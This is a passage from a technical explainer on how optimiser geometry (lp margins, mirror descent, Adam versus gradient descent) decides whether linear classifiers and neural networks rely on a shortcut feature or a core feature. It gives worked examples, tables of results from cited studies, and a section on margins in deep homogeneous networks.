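In the reversed test, the shortcut's contribution changes sign, so the score becomes the training score multiplied by (2 × core share − 1). The classifier therefore labels every example correctly if the core share is above one half and mislabels every example if it is below. At exactly one half, the score is zero and favours neither label.

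Now let k = 16, c = 1/4 and s = 1. Both features have Euclidean length 1, because 16 × (1/4)² = 1.

| p | q | Core contribution ÷ shortcut contribution | Core share | Reversed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∞ | 0 | 0 | all wrong |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.2 | all wrong |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | undecided |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.67 | all correct |
| ∞ | 1 | 4 | 0.8 | all correct |

The choice of p affects the outcome of the reversed test only if s lies between c and kc, here between 1/4 and 4. The core share is above one half for every p if the shortcut is smaller than a single core entry, and below one half for every p if it is larger than the sum of the core entries. Between these limits, the classifier needs a higher p to pass if the shortcut is stronger. With s = 2, for example, it passes only if p is above 4.

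### The direction during training

This example does not depend on how long training lasts. As with the cow on grass and the camel on sand, all examples multiplied by their labels are the same vector, so mirror flow from zero gives the converted weights τz, where τ grows during training. With the potential (1/p)‖w‖ₚ^p, the weights themselves are

wⱼ = (τzⱼ)^(q−1)

Increasing τ scales all the weights by the same factor, so they point in the maximum-margin direction at every moment after the start. The same argument works for finite steps and for any loss that always decreases as the score grows.

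The hyperbolic entropy and the cosh entropy, which produce the l1 and l∞ margins, change shape with distance from the origin, so the direction changes. Near zero, both behave like gradient descent, and the core share is close to 0.5. With the hyperbolic entropy and λ = 1, the core share falls to 0.37 at τ = 2 and 0.15 at τ = 4, and tends to 0. With the cosh entropy, it rises to 0.57 at τ = 2 and 0.77 at τ = 1,000, and tends to 0.8.

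### Swapping the roles

Suppose instead the core feature is the single coordinate of size 1 and the shortcut is the 16 coordinates of size 1/4. For the same five values of p, the core share is then 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.2. The norms with p = 1 and p = 1.5 now pass the reversed test, and p = 3 and p = ∞ fail it.

The potentials and the training data are the same as before. The only difference is which coordinates will stop predicting the label after training. The training set contains no information about that, so any algorithm that passes the reversed test in one version must fail it in the other. The potential selects features by how they are spread over the coordinates, not by whether they are shortcuts. A low p favours a concentrated feature, and a high p favours a spread-out one.

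An experiment in *HORST* comes close to the version with a concentrated core. The researchers drew 80 random inputs with 100 coordinates each and made the label depend on only two coordinates. The other 98 were noise, but with only 80 examples they could separate the training set by chance. A mirror method with an l1 bias put almost all its weight on the two informative coordinates. Gradient descent gave those two slightly larger weights but spread a good deal of weight over the rest, and Adam gave nearly every coordinate a weight of the same size.

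*The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (2017) constructs a more extreme case, in which the model fits the labels as numbers. One feature is the label itself, two are constant, and each of the others appears in only one training example. AdaGrad gives all these features weights of equal size. On a new input, only the label feature and the two constants affect the score, which is proportional to y + 1 + 1. This is positive for both labels, so the classifier labels every new input as positive. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) adds that the solution with the smallest l2 norm classifies every new input correctly.

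Boffi, Tu and Slotine (2022), in *The role of optimization geometry in single neuron learning*, chose the potential to suit a target they knew was sparse. The output of their model was a sigmoid (an S-shaped function) of a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, of which only ten mattered. Training left 971 weights larger than 0.001 with the Euclidean potential and 56 with the hyperbolic entropy. In related tests with 10,000 inputs, the hyperbolic entropy also gave lower errors on new data. This success depended on the target being sparse. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) likewise finds that whether l1 or l2 regularisation works better depends partly on how sparse the process behind the data is.

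### With noise and minority examples

In the example above, both features are perfectly reliable in training. Ortega (2026), in *Spreading a Shortcut Can Reverse AdamW's Advantage over L2*, solves a case exactly in which neither is. The inputs are

x = y(Zv + Su)

The core direction v has length 1 and is spread evenly over four coordinates, and its strength Z is normally distributed with mean 1 and variance 0.1. The shortcut direction u has length 1, and its sign S is +1 in 90% of the examples and −1 in the other 10%, the minority examples.

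Ortega minimises the squared loss under an explicit limit on the weights. The limit is either an l2 ball or an l∞ box, in which no weight may exceed B in size. These are not implicit biases, but they involve the same norms. Ortega sets each limit so that all the solutions have the same loss, 0.1366:

| Limit on the weights | Coordinates holding the shortcut | Weight along the core | Weight along the shortcut | Accuracy in the reversed test |
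|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 ball | any number | 0.489 | 0.273 | 91.9% |
| l∞ box | 1 | 0.501 | 0.251 | 94.3% |
| l∞ box | 4 | 0.429 | 0.429 | 50.0% |

Inside the box, the largest possible weight along a direction u is B‖u‖₁, which is B for a shortcut on one coordinate and 2B for one spread evenly over four. In both box solutions, the core and the shortcut reach their limits, so the ratio of their weights depends only on how the features are spread, even though the shortcut is wrong in a tenth of the examples. In the ball, more weight on the shortcut leaves less for the core, so the less reliable shortcut gets a smaller weight.

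The box does better than the ball in one version and worse in the other, at equal training loss. Ortega measured a similar reversal in small trained networks.

### Rotating the inputs

How widely a feature is spread depends on the coordinates in which someone recorded the inputs. A rotation keeps all lengths and angles but can turn the spread-out core (1/4, …, 1/4) into (1, 0, …, 0). In general, if the core has length 1 and is spread evenly over k coordinates, each entry is 1/√k. With a shortcut of size 1 on one coordinate, the core share is then k^(1−q/2) / (k^(1−q/2) + 1):

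| Coordinates holding the core | p = 1.5 | p = 2 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.91 |

Only the l2 column is constant, for a reason that applies to any rotation of the inputs. If a rotation T replaces every input x with Tx, the weights Tw have the same l2 norm as w and give the same scores, because Tw·Tx = w·x. The rotated problem therefore has the same largest l2 margin, and its maximum-margin classifier makes the same predictions.

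The argument applies to the whole path of gradient descent as well as its limit. If the inputs and starting weights are rotated together, the gradient rotates with them, so each later step is the rotated version of the original one. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) calls this property rotational equivariance and proves it for SGD. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) proves that Adam and sign descent lack it. According to *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026), methods that treat each coordinate separately are typically equivariant only under reorderings of the coordinates and changes of sign.

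With two weights, the l2 unit ball is a disc, which looks the same after any rotation. The l1 unit ball is a diamond, and rotating it by 45 degrees gives a square, the shape of the l∞ unit ball. Rotating two-dimensional inputs by 45 degrees therefore has the same effect as switching from the l1 margin to the l∞ margin.

A small rotation of the data can change the shape of the boundary that Adam learns. DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, trained a small network on two-dimensional data for which the best boundary between the classes is curved. Adam learned a curved boundary, while gradient descent learned a straight one. After the data were rotated by less than six degrees, Adam also learned a straight boundary, which was further from the best one than gradient descent's was. Adam's advantage returned when the researchers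 first used the gradients of the loss to choose new coordinates for the weights.

Some norms other than l2 are also independent of the choice of coordinates. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) derives a test for whether a norm is invariant under rotation. Muon's spectral norm passes, and Adam's l∞ norm fails. For a linear classifier with one output, the weight matrix has a single row, so its spectral norm equals its l2 norm. In the example with 16 core coordinates, steepest descent in the spectral norm would therefore give a core share of 0.5, as gradient descent does.

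Ignoring the coordinates increases the loss when they carry information. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) considers labels that depend on only a few of d inputs. With n training examples that have yes-or-no labels, the expected loss of any rotation-invariant algorithm exceeds the best possible by at least order (d − 1)/n. Methods with a bias towards sparse solutions can do better.

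### Rescaling the inputs

The l2 norm ignores rotations but not changes of scale. Suppose someone multiplies input j by rⱼ, for example by recording a length in centimetres instead of metres. A weight wⱼ on the new input has the same effect as a weight vⱼ = rⱼwⱼ on the old one. Gradient descent on the new inputs minimises the sum of the wⱼ², which equals

Σ (vⱼ/rⱼ)²

In terms of the original inputs, this is the maximum-margin problem for mirror descent with the potential ½Σ(vⱼ/rⱼ)², which weights each coordinate separately. Rescaling the inputs therefore has the same effect as changing the potential.

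With 16 core coordinates of size 1/4, halving the shortcut from 1 to 1/2 raises the core share under gradient descent from 0.5 to 0.8, and doubling the shortcut from 1 to 2 lowers the core share to 0.2. The original inputs gave the same core shares with p = ∞ and p = 1.5, respectively.

Standardising the inputs, a routine preparation step, can have a larger effect than either. It subtracts the mean of each coordinate and divides by its standard deviation. If the two labels are equally common, every entry of z becomes 1. The core share is then 16/17, or 0.94, for every p above 1. With the roles swapped, it is 1/17, or 0.06. Standardising removes the influence of p in this example, but it favours whichever feature occupies more coordinates.

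Quadratic potentials can also mix coordinates, and they are flexible enough to produce any separating classifier. Vaswani, Babanezhad and colleagues (2020), in *To Each Optimizer a Norm, To Each Norm its Generalization*, prove this with an explicit construction. Take any separating weights w, and let ν be a combination of their support vectors with no negative coefficients, scaled so that w·ν = 1. Then define the matrix

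M = ‖w‖₂² I − wwᵀ + ννᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying M by w gives exactly ν, so w meets the KKT conditions for the largest margin in the norm √(wᵀMw). Some quadratic potential therefore leads to a classifier that uses only the core, and another leads to one that uses only the shortcut. To build either matrix this way, however, one must already know which classifier one wants.

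## Why use a shortcut when the core feature alone separates the data?

On the four photographs, the animal's shape alone gives every example the right label. Gradient descent still ends up with the weights (3, 2), which rely partly on the background, because only the lowest score matters for the margin. The cow on grass has a shape value of 1 and the cow on sand has a shape value of 3, so the cow on grass scores lower when only shape is used. Adding weight to the background raises the score of the cow on grass and lowers the higher score of the cow on sand.

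Suppose the cow on sand had the features (1, −2) instead. The two cows' scores would be w₁ + 2w₂ and w₁ − 2w₂, which average w₁. Both scores can be at least 1 only if w₁ is at least 1, so the smallest weights in any lp norm with finite p are (1, 0), which give the background no weight. A shortcut that minority examples contradict is therefore useful only if those examples differ from the others in some other way. They may have a stronger core feature, as in the original photographs, or peculiarities that let the classifier memorise them.

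### Fewer examples need smaller weights

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies this question in tasks where the core feature predicts the label perfectly and has the same distribution in training and in later use. The shortcut takes only two values, +B and −B, and is independent of the core feature once the label is known. These conditions rule out several simpler explanations, such as that the shortcut adds information the core feature lacks.

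Their explanation is that a realistic core feature has many coordinates, and separating more examples with it takes larger weights. They converted images of handwritten digits into random features and separated the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The l2 norm of the maximum-margin classifier grew with the number of training images. They don't prove that the norm must grow, but suspect it does because larger training sets contain more of the rare, difficult images.

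Let w_all be the smallest core weights that give every training example a score of at least 1, and w_min the smallest that do so for the minority examples alone. There are few minority examples, so w_min is much shorter. A classifier can therefore save on norm by using the shortcut for the majority and small core weights for the minority. Nagarajan and colleagues call the gap between the two norms a geometric skew. Writing r for ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖, they prove that with B = 1 the maximum-margin classifier's weight on the shortcut satisfies

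1 − 2√r ≤ w_shortcut ≤ 1/r − 1

Reversing the shortcut lowers the score of an ordinary example by twice the shortcut's weight. An example with a score of 1 is therefore mislabelled if the weight is above 1/2, which the lower bound guarantees when r is below 1/16. When r is close to 1, the upper bound keeps the weight near zero. In the digit task, accuracy in the reversed test fell steadily as the shortcut became more reliable in training.

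Nagarajan and colleagues also describe a statistical skew, which affects the path of training but not its limit. On the balanced points (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a fraction p of the examples at the first, gradient flow from zero with the exponential loss makes the shortcut weight level off at ½ log(p/(1 − p)), or 1.10 for p = 0.9. The core weight keeps growing like log t, so the shortcut's relative contribution shrinks only as 1/log t. To isolate this effect in neural networks, they duplicated the majority examples until these outnumbered the minority ten to one, which leaves the geometry unchanged. The networks trained on this data were more sensitive to changes in the shortcut. On the balanced points, however, any classifier without training errors passes the reversed test, because the test points are copies of the minority examples.

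### The cost of memorising

Now let the core feature be equally strong in every example, but give each minority example a private coordinate, a feature that occurs in no other example. It could be an unusual rock in one photograph. Multiplied by their labels, the examples are

- ordinary examples: (1/4, 1, 0, …, 0)
- K minority examples: (1/4, −1, 0, …, 1, …, 0), each with its 1 in a different place

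The first coordinate is the core feature and the second is the shortcut. A core weight of 4 separates all the data on its own, and this solution has size 4 in every norm.

Suppose the shortcut contributes V to the score of an ordinary example. For the smallest weights every score is exactly 1, so the core contributes 1 − V. A minority example also gets 1 − V from the core, but −V from the shortcut, so its private coordinate has to supply the missing 2V. The weights are therefore 4(1 − V) on the core, V on the shortcut and 2V on each private coordinate. In the l2 norm, the squared size is

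16(1 − V)² + V² + 4KV²

which is smallest at V = 16/(17 + 4K). In the l1 norm the size is 4 + (2K − 3)V for V between 0 and 1, so the best V is 1 for K = 1 and 0 for any larger K. In the l∞ norm the size is the largest of 4(1 − V), V and 2V, which is smallest at V = 2/3 for every K.

| Norm | Core, shortcut and private weights at K = 1 | Their size | Core alone | Passes the reversed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
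| l1 | 0, 1, 2 | 3 | 4 | from K = 2 |
| l2 | 0.95, 0.76, 1.52 | 1.95 | 4 | from K = 4 |
| l∞ | 1.33, 0.67, 1.33 | 1.33 | 4 | never |

With the l2 norm and K = 1, the core feature contributes 0.24 to an ordinary example's score and the shortcut contributes 0.76. In the reversed test, the score is 0.24 − 0.76 = −0.52, so the classifier mislabels the example. The core feature's contribution rises to 0.36 at K = 2, 0.45 at K = 3 and 0.52 at K = 4, where the classifier first labels the example correctly in the reversed test.

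The same calculation works for a core of size c, a shortcut of size s and private coordinates of size m. For any finite p above 1, the shortcut outweighs the core exactly when

1/s^p + K(2/m)^p < 1/c^p

The left side is the p-th power of the norm of a classifier that uses only the shortcut and memorises the exceptions. The right side is the same quantity for a classifier that uses only the core feature. The maximum-margin classifier mixes the two, but relies more on the one with the smaller norm. With the sizes above, the left side exceeds the right once there are 3 minority examples at p = 1.5, 8 at p = 3 and 16 at p = 4.

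A low p now favours the core feature and a high p favours the shortcut, because the memorising weights are spread over K coordinates. The l∞ norm depends only on the largest weight, so memorising a thousand exceptions increases the norm no more than memorising one.

Real data differ from this example in ways that can change the result. Private features may be weak, and even the l∞ classifier would pass if their size were below 1/2. Noise also usually occupies the same coordinates in every example. The l∞ norm needed to memorise K examples then grows roughly like √K, because one set of weights cannot match the signs of K different noise vectors. Ordinary examples have peculiarities too, and the core is rarely equally strong in all of them. A deep network also has to learn its features, which are given as coordinates here.

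### Memorising with noise

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) set the core feature equal to the label. The shortcut is B times the label in most examples and −B times the label in the k minority examples. In every example, the remaining d − 2 coordinates are independent Gaussian noise with variance 1.

In high dimensions, a few noise vectors are nearly perpendicular and have length close to √d. Rotating the data doesn't affect gradient descent, so these vectors act almost like private coordinates of size √d. By the rule above, the shortcut then outweighs the core if 1/B² + 4k/d is below 1. The theorem has similar conditions. It requires that n, the number of examples, is large enough, fewer than a tenth of the examples are in the minority, d is at least C₁k log(3n), and B is above C₂√(d/k), where C₁ and C₂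 are constants. Then, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), the maximum-margin classifier relies more on the shortcut than on the core, and its accuracy on new minority examples is at most 50%.

The proof builds the noise weights by adding up the minority examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its example's label. This raises the score of each minority example in proportion to d. For an ordinary example, the contributions are random and mostly cancel, so the change grows only like √d. With enough coordinates, the classifier can therefore correct the minority examples without misclassifying the others.

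The theorem also covers models with fewer weights than training examples. Such a model can't memorise arbitrary labels for the whole training set, but it only has to memorise the minority examples.

Puli and colleagues show the failure with 1,000 examples, 300 features, B = 10 and a shortcut that is right 90% of the time in training. Even after 50,000 passes through the data, the linear model had 100% training accuracy but scored below 40% when the shortcut was right 10% of the time. The theorem may not explain this run. With about 100 minority examples, its condition on d holds only if C₁ is below 0.38, and the simple rule gives 0.01 + 1.33, which is above 1. At these sizes the noise vectors overlap considerably, and the run may also have been far from its limit.

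*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) tests the role of noise more directly by training a linear model on similar data with and without noise coordinates. Both models learned the shortcut first. Without noise, the model had to increase the weight on the core feature to fit the minority examples, and then classified new minority examples correctly. With noise, it memorised the minority examples and failed on new ones.

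### When the core feature is noisy

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, had already compared the norms needed for memorising when the core feature is too noisy to separate the data. In that setting, a classifier that uses the shortcut has to memorise the minority examples, while one that uses the core feature has to memorise every example on which that feature is misleading or too weak. They show that the squared norm of the best shortcut-based classifier is at most a constant plus a multiple of the number of minority examples, whereas the squared norm of a core-based classifier is at least a multiple of the total number of examples.

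Their theorem covers a nearly noiseless shortcut that is right in at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples. They group the examples by label and shortcut. With enough noise coordinates, the maximum-margin classifier is wrong on at least two thirds of its worst group. With no noise coordinates, a classifier cannot memorise examples, and one trained with extra weight on the minority can have a worst-group error below a quarter.

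Whether more data helps depends on the noise in the core feature. If the core is perfect and equally strong in every example, the penalty for using it stays fixed while the penalty for memorising grows with each new minority example. More data of the same composition then eventually favours the core. If the core is noisy, both penalties grow in proportion to the data, and the shortcut can keep its advantage. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026), which treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the data, also concludes that the preferred feature depends on the amount of training data.

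### Memorisation in trained networks

Sagawa and colleagues used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, to test the effect of model size. The task is to recognise blond hair, and the shortcut is gender, because few of the blond people in the set are men. The training loss gave rare groups extra weight. The narrowest network did not fit all the training data and had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, but the error rose above 60% in wide networks that fitted all the data. Without the extra weight, the worst-group error was high at every size.

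Later work suggests that a network large enough to memorise the exceptions does not necessarily rely more on the shortcut. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) found that under ordinary training, larger models did as well as or better than smaller ones on the worst group. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) found that making pretrained models larger raised worst-group accuracy by up to 12%, even among models that fitted the training set perfectly, but only when the researchers balanced the classes suitably.

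Removing ordinary examples tests the explanation better, because it leaves a core-based classifier fewer examples to memorise. Sagawa and colleagues cut CelebA to 3.4% of its size so that all groups were equally large. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of only 15.1%.

There is also evidence that networks memorise minority examples in particular. Bayat and colleagues estimated how much a network's prediction on an image depends on training on that image. They used Waterbirds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds and the shortcut is the background, water or land. Predictions on minority images, such as waterbirds on land, depended more on training on those images. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025), interventions on selected parts of a network substantially lowered accuracy on the minority but hardly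 changed it on the majority. *FairDropout* (2025) reports that on CelebA, changing the prediction for a minority example required switching off fewer neurons than for a majority example. These experiments show that the networks memorise, but not that they do so because memorising needs a smaller norm.

### Making the scores equal

If maximising the margin leads to the shortcut, a different training goal might avoid it. Puli and colleagues propose giving all training examples the same score. In their linear task, a classifier that uses only the core feature does this. When there are more examples than features, it is also the only solution, up to scale, because the examples give as many independent linear equations as there are weights.

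They therefore designed losses that start to rise again once a score is too high, and call this margin control. One of them, called spectral decoupling in earlier work, adds a penalty to the logistic loss:

log(1 + e^(−u)) + λu²

Another multiplies the score u by a factor that shrinks as u grows, and applies the logistic loss to the product. With a scale T, the product is u/(1 + e^(u/T)), which is largest at about u = 1.28T, so raising the score beyond that increases the loss. A third penalises log(1 + u²), and the fourth reverses the direction of the logistic loss above a threshold.

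The researchers tested all four on CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic comments and the shortcut is the mention of certain demographic groups. They chose the training settings either by worst-group accuracy on validation data or without any information about the groups. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, with the range over the four losses:

| Dataset | Settings chosen with group labels | Ordinary loss | Margin-control losses |
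|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | yes | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% |
| CelebA | no | 57.5% | 70.3–76.7% |
| Waterbirds | yes | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% |
| Waterbirds | no | 69.1% | 74.5–78.7% |
| CivilComments | yes | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% |
| CivilComments | no | 60.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

Every margin-control loss beat the ordinary loss on every dataset, but each figure is an average of only two runs. On CelebA, the ordinary loss's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.4 points when the settings were chosen with group labels, and changing the learning rate and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) could raise that accuracy by more than 20 points.

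The theory does not fully explain these gains. The networks had enough capacity to memorise, and Puli and colleagues acknowledge that many solutions can give equal scores in such models. In the example with private coordinates, the l2 classifier gives every training example a score of exactly 1, yet it fails the reversed test for K up to 3. Puli and colleagues suggest that weight decay helps to choose among the equal-score solutions. They also trained with Adam, whereas their theorem concerns the l2 margin.

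Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) object in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that limiting the scores need not remove the shortcut. If the penalty in spectral decoupling is very strong, all scores stay close to zero, where the logistic loss is almost a straight line with slope −1/2. Adding the penalty to this line gives a parabola, so training amounts to a least-squares fit to scaled-down labels, which has the same direction as a least-squares fit to the original labels.

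In their model, the data form clusters, and most examples belong to clusters that share the shortcut. If the cluster centres are perpendicular and have length 1, the size of the least-squares weight along the centre of a cluster with a fraction π of the data is

π / (σ² + π)

where σ² is the average variance within clusters. For clusters with 45% and 5% of the data, the larger cluster's weight is 6.5 times the smaller one's at σ² = 1, but only 1.02 times at σ² = 0.001. Variation within the clusters therefore keeps the bias towards the shortcut even without a margin to maximise. This doesn't contradict the result on equal scores, which requires a core feature that fits every label exactly.

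### Small weights without a margin

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, find a similar effect in linear regression. The target depends only on the core feature and random noise, and the shortcut is correlated with the core feature. They measure reliance on the shortcut by replacing the core part of each input with that of an unrelated example, then computing the covariance between the model's output and the original label.

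With more examples than weights and no penalty on the weights, this covariance is zero on average. Adding a penalty λ‖w‖₂² makes it positive in the main case, because moving some weight from the core to the shortcut reduces the norm while reducing accuracy only slightly. As λ increases, the covariance rises and then falls, since a very strong penalty shrinks the whole output. With enough data, the value of λ that gives the lowest error on ordinary test data lies in the range where the covariance is still rising. Someone who tunes the penalty on such data will therefore end up with a model that relies partly on the shortcut.

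Bombari and Mondelli also prove that a model with many more random nonlinear features than examples behaves like a linear model with a positive penalty, even when trained without one. In one of their experiments, the equivalent penalty was about 0.05 for a common activation function (the nonlinear step that produces the features) and 0.005 for a nearly linear one. Reliance on the shortcut was clearly positive with the common function and close to zero with the nearly linear one.

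A network can also learn a shortcut without memorising anything, if the core is harder to compute. LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse a two-layer network trained by SGD on fresh examples at every step. The label depends on whether two inputs have the same sign, which no linear function can express, while the shortcut is a single input. They prove that if minority examples are rare enough, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority as the number of inputs grows. This happens even when the network trains on about as many examples as it would need to learn the core without the shortcut. When the minority makes up a fixed share of the data, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the core too but does not forget the shortcut.

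## Does the margin result carry over to deep networks?

The margin result carries over only in part. In a deep network that makes no training errors, mirror flow still increases a margin that depends on its potential, but the theorems no longer guarantee that this margin becomes as large as possible. The norm in the margin covers the weights of every layer, not just those on the input features, so the potential alone does not determine which features the network uses.

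### Margins in homogeneous networks

The main theorems concern homogeneous networks. Multiplying all the weights θ of such a network by c multiplies its output f(θ; x) by a fixed power c^M. Networks with M layers of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, have this property if they have no bias terms (constants added within the layers). As in a linear classifier, the length of θ does not affect the predictions, so the margin again divides the lowest score by a power of the length:

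margin(θ) = min over i of yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) / ‖θ‖^M

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) analyses gradient flow with the exponential loss. Once the training loss L falls below 1, which rules out training errors, the weights grow without limit and a smoothed l2 margin never decreases. The smoothed margin replaces the lowest score with log(1/L), and the two differ by at most the logarithm of the number of examples. Every limiting direction of the weights, suitably rescaled, is a KKT point of the problem of minimising ½‖θ‖₂² while keeping every score at least 1. This is the maximum-margin problem from the linear case, except that θ contains the weights of the whole network.

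Tsilivis, Vardi and Kempe (2025), in *Flavors of Margin*, extend the result to steepest descent in any norm, with infinitely small steps. Their proof that the smoothed margin grows is short. Let g be the size of the gradient in the dual norm, which is the fastest rate at which movement at unit speed can lower the loss. The weights move at speed g, so the loss falls at the rate g². The proof compares the growth of the numerator and denominator in log(1/L)/‖θ‖^M:

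- The length ‖θ‖ grows at a speed of at most g, so the relative growth rate of ‖θ‖^M is at most Mg/‖θ‖.
- The relative growth rate of log(1/L) is g²/(L log(1/L)). Homogeneity implies that −θ·∇L = M Σ e^(−sᵢ)sᵢ, where sᵢ is the score of example i. No score is below log(1/L), so this sum is at least ML log(1/L). It is also at most ‖θ‖g. The relative growth rate of log(1/L) is therefore at least Mg/‖θ‖.

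The numerator thus grows at least as fast as the denominator. The argument works only for the margin in the algorithm's own norm, because it relies on the weights moving at speed g in that norm.

The result about the limit is less general. Tsilivis and colleagues derive the ordinary KKT conditions for norms whose square is smooth, such as the lp norms with 2 ≤ p < ∞. For other norms, including the l1 norm of coordinate descent and the l∞ norm of sign descent, they prove a generalised version, in which a Bregman divergence measures how far a point is from meeting the conditions.

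### The margin for mirror flow

For mirror flow, Jacobs and Montúfar replace the length of the weights with a quantity that comes from the potential:

Q(θ) = θ·∇φ(θ) − φ(θ)

This quantity is ½‖θ‖₂² for gradient flow, (1 − 1/p)‖θ‖ₚ^p for the potential (1/p)‖θ‖ₚ^p, and Σ √(θⱼ² + λ) for the hyperbolic entropy.

When the weights change, the terms in Q that contain dθ cancel, which leaves dQ/dt = θ·d∇φ(θ)/dt = −θ·∇L. If the potential is a sum of one potential per layer, each layer has its own Q, which changes at the rate −W·∇_W L, where W is that layer's weights. Doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of another does not change the output, so this rate is the same for every layer. The difference in Q between any two layers therefore stays constant during training, which Jacobs and Montúfar call the balance equation. As all the layers grow, these differences become negligible, and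 the layers become equally large as measured by Q.

The Q-margin is the lowest score divided by (αQ(θ))^(M/α), where α is the power with which the potential grows far from the origin, equal to p for the lp potentials and 1 for the hyperbolic entropy. Jacobs and Montúfar prove that the smoothed Q-margin never decreases once the loss is below 1, provided the potential meets a further condition, which all of these do. For powers of the lp norm with p ≥ 2, with or without an added quadratic term, the limiting directions are KKT points of the margin problem in the horizon function, which here is the lp norm of all the weights. They derive the same result for the hyperbolic entropy, with the l1 norm. The case 1 < p < 2 remains open.

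A version of the linear theorem also holds for deep networks. In this version, each example's feature vector contains the slope of the network's output with respect to every weight, computed at the limiting direction. Lyu and Li show that the limiting weights are the l2 maximum-margin classifier for these features, and Jacobs and Montúfar prove the corresponding result for the norms of their potentials. However, the features depend on where training ended up. The norm determines how the final network weights the features it has learned, but doesn't by itself determine which features it learns.

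### Few or many active neurons

In a two-layer network f(x) = Σ aⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·x), each term is one neuron. Doubling wⱼ and halving aⱼ leaves the output unchanged, so a neuron's contribution depends on its direction and its strength sⱼ = |aⱼ|‖wⱼ‖ₚ. For a given strength, the minimum of |aⱼ|^p + ‖wⱼ‖ₚ^p is 2sⱼ^(p/2), reached when |aⱼ| = ‖wⱼ‖ₚ. The margin problem therefore becomes minimising the sum of sⱼ^(p/2).

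A neuron of strength 1 computes the same function as four copies of strength 1/4, but the costs differ:

| Potential | Cost of a neuron | One neuron of strength 1 | Four copies of strength 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic entropy (l1) | √s | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient descent (l2) | s | 1 | 1 |
| Power of the l3 norm | s^1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The hyperbolic entropy thus favours solutions with a few active neurons and the l3 potential favours solutions with many, while gradient descent favours neither a single neuron nor copies of it.

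The feature depends on the directions wⱼ and not on the number of active neurons, since the copies in the table all respond to the same thing. In the earlier example, a core feature is spread over 16 coordinates, a shortcut is on one, and every input is its label times the same vector z. A neuron needs the least strength when wⱼ·z is as large as possible for a wⱼ of unit lp norm, and finding that wⱼ is the linear maximum-margin problem. The best two-layer network uses neurons in this direction for one class and in the opposite direction for the other. Its core share is therefore the same as before: 0 for the hyperbolic entropy, 0.5 for gradient descent and 0.67 for the l3 potential. The linear result carries over completely in this example, provided training finds the best solution.

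### Experiments with small networks and with VGG-16

Jacobs and Montúfar tested the theory on labels from a "teacher" network with three neurons. They trained two-layer "student" networks with 100 neurons on 200 points from a circle until the loss fell below 10^(−50), which required raising the learning rate as the loss shrank. They also trained three-layer students in a similar way. The table gives each average margin as a percentage of the largest one in its row:

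| Student | Norm for the margin | Hyperbolic entropy | Gradient descent | l3 potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | l1 | 100% | 5.5% | 3.6% |
| Two layers | l2 | 94% | 100% | 99% |
| Two layers | l3 | 26% | 76% | 100% |
| Three layers | l1 | 100% | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| Three layers | l2 | 56% | 100% | 85% |
| Three layers | l3 | 3% | 51% | 100% |

Each method reached a larger margin in its own norm than the other methods did. In the two-layer students, the hyperbolic entropy concentrated the weights on a few neurons that pointed in the teacher's directions. The l3 potential also learned these directions but spread them over all the active neurons, and gradient descent produced a more diffuse pattern. So the potentials changed the networks' internal structure considerably, but these data contain no shortcut. The comparison also does not show how close any network came to the largest possible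 margin.

The effect was smaller in a more realistic network. Jacobs and Montúfar trained VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They left out batch normalisation, momentum and weight decay, and kept bias terms only in the first layer, where they act like weights on a constant input and so preserve homogeneity. After 1,000 passes through the data, validation accuracy was 81.26% ± 0.15 with gradient descent, 81.26% ± 0.12 with an l10 potential and 81.96% ± 0.41 with the hyperbolic entropy.

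The 0.7-point advantage is an average over three runs, and it may partly reflect the learning rate. Each method used the better of two rates, 0.1 and 0.2, but gradient descent and the l10 potential diverged at 0.2. The evidence on the weights is clearer. The potentials produced visibly different distributions of weight sizes in the first layer, but nearly the same distribution in the last. Removing the smallest weights reduced accuracy less after training with the hyperbolic entropy than after gradient descent, and more after training with the l10 potential. The experiment did not measure which features of the photographs the networks used.

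### When training misses the largest margin

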